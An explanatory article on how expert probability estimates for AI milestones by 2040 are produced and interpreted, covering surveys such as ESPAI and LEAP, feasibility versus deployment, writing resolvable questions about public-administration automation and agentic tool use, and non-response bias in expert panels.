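# Expert probability estimates for AI milestones by 2040

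## What a probability for 2040 states, and who publishes such estimates

An expert probability estimate for artificial intelligence (AI) is a figure such as "a 30% chance by 2040". Researchers ask a group of people how likely AI is to reach a milestone by a given year, then combine the answers into one number. A milestone is an event, or a level of capability or use, that AI either has or has not reached by that year.

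One such milestone is a large public administration, such as a tax authority or benefits agency, that runs mostly on software with far fewer staff than today. The World Economic Forum (2026) describes a case in which a citizen applies for housing benefit at nine on a Sunday evening, and by Monday morning the systems of three agencies have checked the documents and approved the application without any government employee logging in. *The Agentic State* (2025), a white paper on AI in government, describes entire back offices where software settles the ordinary cases and people see only the unusual ones.

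Another milestone is that agentic systems control most AI tools. An AI tool does a job on request, such as translating a letter or reading an invoice. An agentic system pursues a goal over many steps. According to Financial Express' *AI and 2030*, it breaks the goal into tasks, uses software to do them, checks the results and carries on with little human help. Once AI reaches this milestone, other AI systems will usually call AI tools, rather than people. Estonia's government chatbot, Bürokratt, gives an early idea of this. Its makers first coded it by hand and, according to *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026), are now adding a language model that looks up information in the state's databases. In the long run, they want Bürokratt to direct the agent systems of government agencies.

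Ministries want probabilities for such milestones because staffing, procurement and law often commit them for ten years or more. A caseworker who joins an agency at 30 in 2026 will be 44 in 2040, with much of her career ahead. A large computer contract can tie an office to one design for a decade, from tender to the end of support. A statute that lets software decide claims has to pass a parliament and then survive court challenges. An agency that puts the chance of near-complete automation by 2040 at 5% has reason to recruit differently from one that puts it at 60%.

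The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) advises planners to use forecasts for building scenarios and not as dates to optimise around. It points out that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would raise or lower that chance. Language models largely drafted the report, and researchers checked it.

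### Probability as degree of belief

A probability that an AI milestone will be reached by 2040 is a degree of belief. It measures how strongly a person expects the event, given the information she has. An insurer can count how many of last year's drivers had an accident, but nobody can run the years to 2040 a hundred times and count how often the milestone is reached. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, accordingly labels its main graph "aggregate subjective probability". *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), published by the Hungarian business site Portfolio, warns readers that the figures for catastrophic outcomes in a recent survey of AI researchers are judgements, not measured frequencies.

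Such a belief still has a definite meaning, which can be illustrated with a bet. Someone who puts the chance at 30% should be indifferent between a ticket that pays €100 if AI reaches the milestone by the end of 2040 and one that pays €100 if she draws a red ball from an urn of 30 red and 70 white balls. Expressed as odds, her belief is 30 to 70, or about 0.43. To be consistent, she must also give a 70% chance that AI doesn't reach the milestone in time, and at least a 30% chance that it does so by 2045.

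An expert's probability for 2040 expresses only that expert's judgment. Two experts can give 10% and 60% for the same milestone without either making an arithmetic error, because they know different things or weigh the same things differently. The outcome alone can't show which of them judged better, since an event with a 30% probability should still happen fairly often. Testing an expert's 30% forecasts requires looking at many of them together to see whether about 30% of the events happened.

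### The curve of probability against year

A person who has a view about 2040 presumably has one about 2035 and 2050 as well. Plotted against the year, her probabilities form a curve that can rise or stay flat but never fall, since whatever has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. Here are some points from an invented forecast:

| By the end of | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 | 2075 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
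| Probability | 6% | 18% | 30% | 50% | 63% | 75% |

A single forecast can give a milestone a 30% probability by 2040 and a 50% probability by 2050. A newspaper could fairly headline that forecast "Experts doubt breakthrough by 2040" or "Experts expect breakthrough by mid-century". Experts answer a fixed-year question by estimating the probability for a given year, such as 2040, and a fixed-probability question by estimating the year when the probability reaches a given level, such as 50%.

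If the curve gives 30% by 2040 and 50% by 2050, and 2040 passes without the milestone, the chance of reaching it by 2050 is about 29%. This is the 20 percentage points between the two dates divided by the 70 that remain after 2040. The curve need not reach 100%, because a forecaster may believe that AI could fail to reach the milestone at all.

Survey researchers build such curves from a few answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked each respondent for three pairs of year and probability, then fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to them.

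The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a curve close to the invented one for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as a commercial system that outperforms very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. These percentages assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought only 80% likely. Multiplying by that 80% gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These results are rough, since the product of two medians need not be the median of the products, but they suggest that the probability without the assumption reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065. Quoting "50% by 2050" without the condition therefore makes the forecast several years too early.

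### Feasibility and deployment

Suppose that in 2034 a software firm demonstrates a system that handles the housing-benefit office's claims from start to finish as accurately as its staff. Automating the office is now feasible, because a system that can do the task exists. But the office's forty caseworkers still process the claims, because the law requires an official's signature and the contract for the old system runs for another five years. Deployment happens when the new system is actually processing claims at the scale the question specifies, which may be in 2036, in 2050 or never.

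Much of the best-known survey evidence concerns feasibility. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", and explained that a task is feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", which is slightly looser than requiring the system to exist already. Both milestones described above concern deployment, because organisations must change how they work before an administration sheds staff or agents control most tools. A survey's feasibility figure for 2040 is therefore an upper limit for the matching deployment figure, which may be much lower.

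How long AI's economic effects would lag behind its capabilities is disputed. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories in which the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption. They add that software spreads much faster than wiring, with ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, and that capable AI might speed up its own adoption. They note that an AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

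One blogger's forecasts show how much the distinction between feasibility and deployment can matter for a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a list of personal views, gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. It separately forecasts the "diffusion gap", the time from that point until AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs, giving a 25% chance that it lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. Drawing straight lines between the stated points and treating the gap as independent of the arrival date gives a probability by 2040 of about 64% for feasibility and between 25% and 30% for deployment. The calculation is crude, but the two figures would remain well apart under any reasonable way of joining the points.

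### Kinds of source

Surveys of AI researchers go to people who have published at leading conferences or in leading journals. The main example is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a series from the research group AI Impacts. Its 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.

Some estimates come from standing panels, in which largely the same experts are surveyed repeatedly. This makes it easier to tell whether an estimate moved because experts changed their minds or because different people answered. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one such panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists every month.

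Superforecasters are people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. Most are valued as skilled generalists. LEAP reports their answers next to the experts' answers.

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold collect probabilities from many volunteers or traders and reward accuracy with scores or market gains. Their estimates can change in response to a new AI model well before the next annual survey, but each platform has to write a narrow, checkable version of the question.

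In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing how the others reasoned. MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland ran one on AI risk in late 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries and three rounds, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The experts rated 24 kinds of harm, not milestones in AI use. *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (GlobeNewswire, 2026) cautions against combining the 24 probabilities into an overall figure because the categories overlap.

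Trend models extend a measured quantity into the future. Some project when computing power will match an estimate of what the human brain uses. Others follow the length of task that AI can complete on its own. Sarma and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace since. The result of a trend model depends on a judgement about how the measured quantity relates to the milestone.

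Some prominent studies of the coming decades give no probability for any milestone and should not be read as implying one. Imagining the Digital Future (2024) surveyed 328 experts about life in 2040, but its main question was open-ended and the answers are essays. According to Financial Express, the British government's "AI Scenarios 2030" describes possible futures without predicting any of them.

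### The Müller and Bostrom survey

People have polled AI specialists about the arrival of human-level machines since at least the early 1970s. At a Dartmouth conference in 2006, 41% of respondents thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought it would take more than fifty years. Müller and Bostrom (2016) collect these earlier results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* and report the survey that became the usual point of reference. They ran it in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 answers to 549 invitations. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2040. Across the four groups surveyed, the median year for a 50% chance ranged from 2040 to 2050, which is the range people usually quote. The overall median year for a 90% chance was 2075.

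Respondents gave a 10% chance that a machine able to do most human jobs would exist by 2022. No such machine existed by then, but this is very weak evidence against their estimate, which implied a 90% chance of that outcome.

Non-response is a more serious concern. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused to take part in "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom then personally emailed 28 non-respondents to urge them to answer, and three did. Their answers gave no sign that the majority who had not responded expected later dates, but three answers are too few to show much either way.

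In the ESPAI surveys, the even-odds year was 2061 in 2016 and, as Portfolio reports, 2042 in late 2024. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports an even-odds year of 2060 from a 2019 survey. The difference between Müller and Bostrom's 2040 and ESPAI's 2061 does not prove that experts came to expect slower progress, because ESPAI asked about a harder milestone, machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The shift within ESPAI is better evidence of changed expectations, since its definition stayed nearly the same.

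### The steps of an estimate

Producing an estimate takes five steps, and the Müller and Bostrom survey shows how much can depend on each of them.

A probability estimate first needs a clear definition of the milestone. Müller and Bostrom described theirs as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They later conceded that they might have done better to specify whether "most" meant most of the professions on a list or the professions in which most people work. "Far fewer staff" in a public administration must be defined just as carefully, with resolution criteria, written rules that a judge could later use to decide whether the milestone was reached.

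Whoever runs a survey must next choose whom to ask. Müller and Bostrom approached participants at a conference on the philosophy of AI and two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek association of AI researchers, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. The AGI participants were the most willing to reply and supplied 72 of the 170 answers. Their median was 2040, while those of the other groups lay between 2048 and 2050, so without them the headline year would have been close to 2050. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that only 29 of the respondents were leading experts.

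Müller and Bostrom used a fixed-probability question, in which respondents gave a year for each of 10%, 50% and 90% probability or ticked a box for "never". They first asked about promising research approaches, so that respondents would think about what the machine required before estimating when it would arrive.

The fourth step is to combine the answers, and the choice of rule changed the result by four decades. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040, while the mean of the same answers was 2081. The form accepted any year up to 5000, so a few very late dates raised the mean. Both figures omit people who ticked "never", who made up 4% of respondents at the 50% mark and 16.5% at the 90% mark.

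Müller and Bostrom asked when a capable machine would exist, assuming that science continued "without major negative disruption". They wrote that they wanted to "gauge the perception" in the field, not to obtain well-founded predictions. Their median of 2040 therefore means that, under that assumption, about half of the respondents who named a year gave a date before 2040 for even odds of such a machine, and about half gave a later date. A ministry that read this as an even chance of running its offices without most of their staff by 2040 would be mistaking an estimate of feasibility for one of deployment.

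## Defining the two milestones so that they can be judged

Both milestones, as worded so far, are too vague for a judge to score in January 2041. Suppose a benefits agency had 100,000 staff in 2026 and has 60,000 in 2040. One judge might accept this as "far fewer staff", while another might object that 20,000 of the people who left now do the same work for a contractor. The wording allows both readings, and the experts who gave probabilities in 2026 could also have interpreted it differently, so one expert's 10% and another's 60% may refer to different events.

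The first principle in the *FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting platform, is that everyone should understand, before and after the event, which outcomes count. Phrases from policy papers rarely work as forecasting questions without more detail. For example, *The Agentic State* describes AI that acts "with minimal human intervention", and a judge would have to guess whether one signature per hundred cases is minimal. Wording can also push the answers up or down, and Sarma and colleagues list these framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

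### Automating a large public administration

The milestone covers only bodies with at least 100,000 administrative staff in 2026, because a small office can change quickly. A town permit office with twelve clerks might replace nine of them by buying one product, while an agency with 100,000 staff would have to change many kinds of work at once.

The question must also state how many bodies have to succeed. "A large public administration" normally means at least one, anywhere in the world, which is a much easier condition to meet than success at one named agency. If 20 bodies qualified and each had an independent 3% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. The chances aren't independent, because the agencies would buy similar technology, so the figure would be between 3% and 46%. The question should therefore include a list of the bodies that qualify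 in 2026.

Administrative staff are the people who process cases, answer enquiries about them, supervise that work, or support it with personnel, finance and computer services. Soldiers, teachers, nurses and police officers on patrol are not included. The count should use full-time equivalents, in which two half-time clerks equal one full-time clerk, because otherwise an agency that replaces part-time staff with full-time staff appears to shrink.

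The definition should put a number on "far fewer". A 20% fall in staff could come from a hiring freeze and ordinary office software, while requiring a 90% fall would exclude agencies most people would call automated. The limit of 25% of the 2026 staff is a judgement call. A researcher who is unsure can ask about limits of 50%, 25% and 10% together. A consistent respondent will never give a stricter limit a higher probability than a looser one.

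The fall can be measured in total staff or in staff per case, and the choice can determine whether the milestone has been met. Suppose an agency has 100,000 people handling 50 million cases a year, or 2 staff per 1,000 cases. If 40,000 people handle 80 million cases in 2040, staff per case has dropped to a quarter of the original level, but total staff has dropped only to 40%. If parliament instead abolishes a benefit and 25,000 people handle the remaining 12.5 million cases, total staff has dropped to a quarter, although each case takes as much labour as before.

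Staff per case is also easy to distort. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* warns that agents acting for citizens could greatly increase the number of requests agencies receive. If software answered millions of trivial requests, the ratio would fall even if no jobs were cut. It is safer to require that total staff fall to a quarter while the caseload, counting only the types of case that existed in 2026, doesn't shrink.

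An agency can cut staff by letting its service get worse, so the question needs measures of quality that the agency already publishes, such as the share of decisions that miss the legal deadline, the error rate that auditors find in a sample of files, and the share of decisions that courts or tribunals overturn. Each measure must be no worse than in 2026, so that faster decisions can't make up for more wrong ones.

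Outsourcing can greatly reduce an agency's own staff without reducing the number of people who do its work. According to Route Fifty's *Will AI take my job?* (2025), many small local governments in the United States struggle to hire IT staff and increasingly turn to outside vendors. A large agency could do the same with its casework. If it keeps 25,000 people on the payroll and pays for 30,000 at a contractor, 55,000 people still do the work. Both the count and the 2026 baseline must therefore include contractors and employees of other public bodies, in proportion to the hours they spend on the agency's cases.

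If a government dismissed half an agency's staff to save money, nobody could later prove how many would have left because of AI. It is easier to judge what share of cases software settles without an official working on the individual case. If the remaining officials do everything by hand after the cut, that share stays low and the milestone isn't reached.

The definition counts all software, whether or not it is AI. Modern systems mix hand-written rules with models that learned from data, and a judge would struggle to separate their contributions. The resulting probability therefore covers automation in general and is an upper limit on the probability of automation that depends on AI.

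These choices give the following draft:

> By 31 December 2040, at least one body on the attached list of public bodies with at least 100,000 full-time-equivalent administrative staff in 2026 will have completed a calendar year in which it (a) handled at least as many cases as in 2026, counted by the 2026 case types; (b) used, on average, no more than a quarter of its 2026 administrative staff, counting contractors and staff of other bodies in both years; (c) settled at least three quarters of its cases by software, without an official working on the individual case; and (d) had no higher a share of late decisions, of errors found at audit, or of decisions overturned on appeal than in 2026.

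A draft like this can be tested on invented outcomes before any expert sees it. The agency in the table had 100,000 staff and 50 million cases in 2026.

| Outcome in 2040 | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 24,000 staff in all, 52 million cases, same quality, software settles 80% | Yes | Meets every condition |
| 24,000 on the payroll, 30,000 at contractors | No | 54,000 people do the work |
| 40,000 staff, 80 million cases | No | Total staff is still 40% of the 2026 level |
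| 24,000 staff after a budget cut, twice as many late decisions | No | Quality has fallen |
| 24,000 staff, same caseload and quality, officials work on half the cases | No | Software settles too few cases |

The judge also needs a source of figures. A question from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, is a useful model. As quoted on Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, LEAP asked what share of working hours a future round of a St. Louis Fed study would estimate as assisted by generative AI. If that study is no longer suitable, a panel appointed by the institute can choose a similar one.

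Figures from a named source can still change. LEAP's respondents saw a starting value of 2% for that question, taken from an early version of a research paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) used its midpoint of 4.1%. The starting value had doubled even though the way people worked had not changed. For the administration question, the writer should store the 2026 figures with the question and fix the definitions behind them. Annual reports appear late, so the judge should accept figures published up to the end of 2042.

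### Agentic systems controlling most AI tools

The milestone "Agentic systems control most AI tools" contains four ambiguous terms. Unlike an ordinary language model, an agentic system pursues a goal over many steps, but a judge who counts calls needs a test that applies to each call.

A workable test is whether the system itself chose to use the tool. If a woman pastes a letter into an assistant and asks for a translation, she made the choice, even if the assistant passes the letter to a separate translation model. If she asks the assistant to arrange her move to Lisbon, and it sends her new lease to the translation model as one of its steps, the agentic system made the choice. Calls from a script that sends every new invoice to a reading program at midnight belong in the total but not in the agents' share, because the script is neither a person nor an agent.

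The question also needs a definition of "AI tool". According to *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, researchers disagree about whether hand-coded software is AI. Florida's benefits platform, ACCESS, for example, applies rules that people wrote. A simple solution is to count only programs that rely on a model trained on data. The language model that an agent runs on should not count as one of its tools. The agent calls that model at every step, so an agent that took more steps than necessary would raise its own share of the calls.

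"Control" has three readings, which call for separate questions:

- **Capability:** one agentic system is able to operate most AI tools. A laboratory could test this by drawing 200 tools at random and giving the system a few standard tasks on each. This is a question of feasibility.
- **Use:** agentic systems make most of the calls to AI tools. This is a question of deployment, which a judge can answer from records of calls.
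- **Authority:** agentic systems decide on most calls without human approval. Approval here means that a person sees the specific action and can refuse it before it takes effect. Permission granted once, when someone installs the system, is not enough.

The authority reading depends on whether the share is taken from all calls or only from agents' calls. Suppose that agents make 60% of all calls, and that 70% of those go ahead without approval. Unapproved calls are then most of the agents' calls but only 42% of all calls. If the share is taken from all calls, the probability for authority can never exceed the probability for use, because every unapproved agent call is also an agent call. Capability has no such fixed relation to use, since many specialised agents could together make most calls even if none of them could operate most tools.

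"Most" also depends on whether tools or calls are counted, so two experts who expect the same future could give opposite answers. If ten AI tools receive 1,000 calls a day, agents might make all 900 calls to the two most popular tools, while people make the 100 calls to the other eight. Agents would then control 20% of the tools by count and 90% by use. If agents and people swapped tools, agents would control 80% by count and 10% by use.

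Counting by tool is also flawed because a firm can release one model under fifty names. Counting by call favours agents if they make more calls per task than people do. Suppose that people and agents complete 100 tasks, of which agents do 10. If an agent needs 50 calls per task and a person needs one, agents make 500 of the 590 calls, or about 85%, though they do only a tenth of the tasks. The share of calls therefore measures who operates the tools, and a separate count of tasks is needed to measure who does the work.

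For the use reading, the draft could be:

> In at least one calendar year up to and including 2040, agentic systems will make more than half of all calls to AI tools at the twenty providers with the highest revenue from such tools that year. A call counts as an agent's if the system itself chose to use the tool. Calls to the language model an agent runs on do not count.

The definition must identify the providers by a rule, because some of the largest in 2040 may not exist yet. Restricting it to twenty providers leaves out models that people run on their own machines, where a judge can't see the calls. The draft treats the milestone as reached once the agents' share has passed one half "in at least one calendar year", so a later deadline can't have a lower probability than an earlier one. A question about the share in 2040 alone might deserve a lower probability than one about 2036, because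 the share could pass one half in 2036 and fall back by 2040.

A version that measures authority would count only agent calls that no person had approved individually. Providers may have no record of approvals given inside a customer's software, so this version would need an audited sample of customers.

### Letting a later panel decide

Some milestones are too broad to judge by any published statistic. For its question about overall AI progress by the end of 2030, LEAP therefore asked respondents to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would later choose each of three scenarios as the best match. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can write a good literature review and handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person a day. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The moderate scenario lies between them.

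The average answers were 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. In the first release of their report, Murphy and colleagues presented these figures as the chances that the scenarios would happen. But the figures are shares of votes, not probabilities. A candidate who is forecast to win 55% of the vote might have an 80% or 90% chance of winning the election.

The forum writer titotal, following up an objection by another reader, showed that the report had mixed up three questions:

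- How likely is it that progress will be rapid?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panelists will choose "rapid"?

LEAP asked for the share of panelists, but a footnote described the question as asking about the most common choice, and the main text reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress.

A hypothetical respondent might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and expect 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. Her mean forecast for that share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, but her median is 20%, because she thinks that outcome more likely than not. As titotal pointed out, which answer is better depends on the scoring rule. Squared error favours 36% and absolute error favours 20%, so neither rule would lead her to answer 23%, the probability that readers of the report want to know.

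Nobody can recover the respondents' real probabilities from their answers. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages. At least one superforecaster later said he had answered as if asked for his own probability, and others may have done the same.

The institute corrected the text, which now reports that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to say that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The researchers defended using a panel because a vote allows them to score the forecasts later, and argued that the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings. titotal accepted that one question out of 18 didn't invalidate the rest, but recommended also asking for the respondent's own probability, even though nobody could score it. That seems right, because a reader can then separate a respondent's view of AI from her view of the panel.

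Another reader had objected that the slow scenario already contained a lot of progress, including robots that unload dishwashers in some homes, and that respondents couldn't choose "less than this". One of the report's authors replied that "best match" covers such cases. It does, but a vote for "slow" could then come from a panelist who expected all of that progress or from one who expected almost none.

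*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a later survey by some of the same researchers, used a clearer question. It kept the three scenarios but asked for the probability that a panel of experts would judge each one the best match. It also told respondents that a capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today, and that adoption is a separate matter. Economists gave the rapid scenario 14.0% on average, and superforecasters 12.6%. These figures are well below LEAP's 23%, but the surveys had different respondents, so the change in wording may explain only part of the gap. The caption to the main graph again leaves out the panel, describing the results as the probability that a scenario most closely describes the real world.

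Settling a question about 2040 by vote also requires a panel that can be convened when the question comes due. Karger and colleagues describe LEAP as a three-year survey, and it began in June 2025, so the institute may have to reconvene its panelists even to settle a question about the end of 2030. For the two milestones, a panel is best used only where data are missing, such as when an agency stops publishing its error rate. The question should name an institution that will appoint, say, seven auditors in 2041 and instruct them to vote yes or no on whether the written conditions were met. Experts today would then estimate the probability that a majority will vote yes.

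### Checklist for a resolvable question

- State whether the milestone concerns feasibility or deployment.
- Say whether one case anywhere is enough, or name the bodies or systems that must succeed.
- Replace words such as "large", "most" and "far fewer" with numbers, and give the denominator for every share.
- Store the baseline figures with the question, and say what happens if someone later revises them.
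- Rule out the easy ways of meeting the wording without the substance, such as outsourcing, worse service or a smaller caseload.
- Give an exact end date, and say whether a milestone reached earlier and then lost still counts.
- Name the source of the data, a substitute for it, and the person or panel that decides if both fail.
- If a panel will vote, ask for the probability of its verdict, and ask separately for the respondent's own probability of the event.
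- Give the draft and a dozen invented outcomes to two people who had no part in writing it, and rewrite any condition on which their verdicts differ.

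## Choosing whom to ask, and what their past forecasts show

A well-written question still needs people who know enough to answer it. An expert on language models can judge whether software will be good enough to settle a disputed disability claim, but she probably knows much less about whether a benefits agency could then cut its staff by three quarters.

### The knowledge each milestone requires

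Public-sector managers know how many of an agency's cases are routine and how long it takes to replace an old computer system. Lawyers know whether a statute lets software refuse a claim, and how courts have treated such refusals. Negotiators for civil servants or their employers know how fast an agency can shrink. An agency that hires nobody and loses 5% of its staff each year still has 49% of its original staff after 14 years. To get down to 25%, it would have to lose about 9.4% each year.

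Knowledge of software markets matters most for the agent milestone. The share of calls that agents make will depend on how providers price those calls, whether firms let agents into their systems, and how much automated traffic still comes from ordinary scripts. Legal knowledge matters mainly for the version about authority, because a firm that is liable for an agent's payments has a reason to keep approving them. Knowledge of labour relations matters less, since agents can take over calls without anybody losing a job.

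Suppose an AI researcher is 90% sure that software able to settle three quarters of an agency's cases will exist by 2032. If she gives an agency a 10% chance of completing the change by 2040 once the software exists, her probability for the milestone is about 9%. If she gives it a 50% chance, her probability is 45%. Her expertise helps her estimate whether the software will exist, but she may never have studied what determines whether an agency completes the change. Grace and colleagues acknowledge in the ESPAI survey that AI researchers may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect AI's course.

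LEAP provides some evidence that people's fields affect their forecasts less than one might expect. In its first three rounds, Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely significant differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. But LEAP recruits its policy specialists from institutions that lead the debate about AI, and it has no category for people who run benefits agencies or bargain over their staffing, so we can't infer that these people would give similar forecasts. A panel on the administration milestone should probably give them at least half the seats, since much of the uncertainty lies in their fields.

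### How four panels found their members

ESPAI and LEAP recruit in very different ways, and two other surveys differ from both. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked foreign policy experts about AI in 2035, and Brandt and Segal summarise the answers in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center ran a canvass on life in 2040, and Rainie and Anderson (2024) describe its methods in *A New Age of Enlightenment?*.

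| Panel | People approached | People who answered | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | 18,459 working email addresses of AI authors | 2,778 | 15% |
| LEAP, 2025 | About 4,000 experts on its lists, plus referrals | 339 | About 8% |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Not stated in the summary | 350 | Unknown |
| Elon University, 2023 | 2,000 directly, plus anyone to whom they sent the link | 328 | Unknown |

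If ESPAI's 2,778 respondents were a random sample, a percentage based on all of them would have a margin of error of about two points. But they were the 15% of invitees who chose to reply. If that 15% gave a milestone a 30% chance on average, and the other 85% would have given it 20%, the average for the whole group would be 21.5%. Sending more invitations wouldn't correct this error if the same kinds of people kept replying.

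Grace and colleagues tried to reduce the problem in advance. They collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences and in one journal, and found email addresses for 92% of them. Their invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", which gave people with strong views on AI risk less reason to opt in. In a pilot, they offered half the recipients $50. This raised the response rate substantially, so they extended the offer to everyone.

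They then compared 369 people who had answered with 589 who hadn't, using public information about their careers. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average author, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

These gaps distort a forecast only if the missing people would have answered differently. Most of the traits had no significant link with respondents' forecasts, but education in Asia did. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than the others did. Suppose 40% of the invited authors had studied in Asia and were 84% as likely to reply as average. They would then supply about 34% of the answers, and the average date would be roughly eight months too late, which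 is small compared with the disagreement among respondents.

The comparison can't rule out that people who expect fast progress were more willing to reply, because public career records don't show such opinions. However, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when such machines would arrive, so enthusiasts can't have made up most of the sample.

LEAP's organisers wanted the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. They listed highly cited computer scientists, people who had written top-rated conference papers, economists who study AI, people who had worked on leading models, and research staff at policy institutions. They also invited people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential figures in AI, and 172 people whom other invitees had recommended. Of the 1,640 industry professionals on the lists, 57 took part (3.5%), compared with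 96 of the 881 policy professionals (11%).

The gap between who was invited to LEAP and who responded was largest for two groups. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement about using resources to do the most good, made up 14% of invitees but 28% of first-round respondents. Some of the movement's members work on catastrophic risks from AI. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents.

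The researchers corrected for such gaps by raking, which adjusts each person's weight until the panel matches the original lists on several traits. If affiliation with Effective Altruism were the only trait, each affiliated respondent would have a weight of 0.5 and everyone else a weight of about 1.2. Murphy and colleagues found that weighting didn't substantially change any result. This is reassuring about the traits they measured, but laboratory employees who agreed to join may still think differently from those who declined, and giving more weight to those who joined doesn't add the missing views.

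LEAP also invited 67 superforecasters, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* counts 60 on the panel. Most of them had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Most of the members of the public had taken part in the institute's earlier projects and worked hard at them, so they are likely to be more patient with forecasting than most people. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, the median expert 44 and the median member of the public 29. LEAP ties some of its payments to accuracy, whereas ESPAI paid people only for taking part.

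Elon University sent its canvass to people it had identified in earlier studies, including some who had made predictions about the internet in the early 1990s, and to more than 1,000 new people. Recipients could forward the link, so nobody knows how many people saw it. The multiple-choice questions drew answers from 251 people, and 166 wrote about life in 2040. Among those who gave a main area of interest, a third were professors or teachers, 14% were futurists or consultants, and 9% were technology developers or administrators.

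Rainie and Anderson call the canvass "non-scientific". During the same period, the polling firm Ipsos asked 1,021 Americans about AI, using a panel it recruits through randomly chosen telephone numbers and addresses. The poll's results can therefore be generalized to Americans, while the canvass's results describe only the people who answered it.

Readers can't tell whom the Council on Foreign Relations' 350 respondents represent without knowing how it recruited them. The respondents should be well placed to judge whether governments will reach agreements on AI, but that expertise doesn't help them judge how quickly a tax office can change its procedures.

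### How much the choice of conference matters

A 2018 survey shows that the answers can depend on where organisers recruit experts. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, approached randomly chosen attendees at two large AI conferences in Stockholm, ICML and IJCAI, and at a smaller event in Prague on human-level AI. They collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete answers. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks people are paid to do.

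The researchers then used a regression to separate the effect of the conference from the effects of occupation, region and gender. The conference had a significant effect on every forecast. Attendees of the Prague event expected earlier dates and expressed less uncertainty about them. Participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence also gave the earliest median date in the Müller and Bostrom survey.

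People who expect human-level AI soon are presumably more likely to attend a conference about it, and the talks may strengthen their belief. In either case, selecting attendees at random within a conference doesn't remove the difference between conferences.

It is unclear whether the Stockholm or Prague group was more willing to answer. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give completion rates of 37.5% for Stockholm and 50.6% for Prague, but their counts imply about 42% for Stockholm (119 answers from 286 addresses) and 38% for Prague (45 from 120).

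Recruitment also affects non-experts' answers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report results from *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, in which two groups of AI and robotics researchers gave median dates of 2065 and 2061 for a 50% chance of human-level machines. The non-experts, 548 online readers of an article about an AI system that had beaten a professional at poker, gave 2039. In LEAP, by contrast, the public expects slower progress than the experts on most questions. An article about an AI victory probably attracts people who are already impressed by AI, so neither sample should be called "the public" without a description of how its members were recruited.

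### Forecasts for 2025

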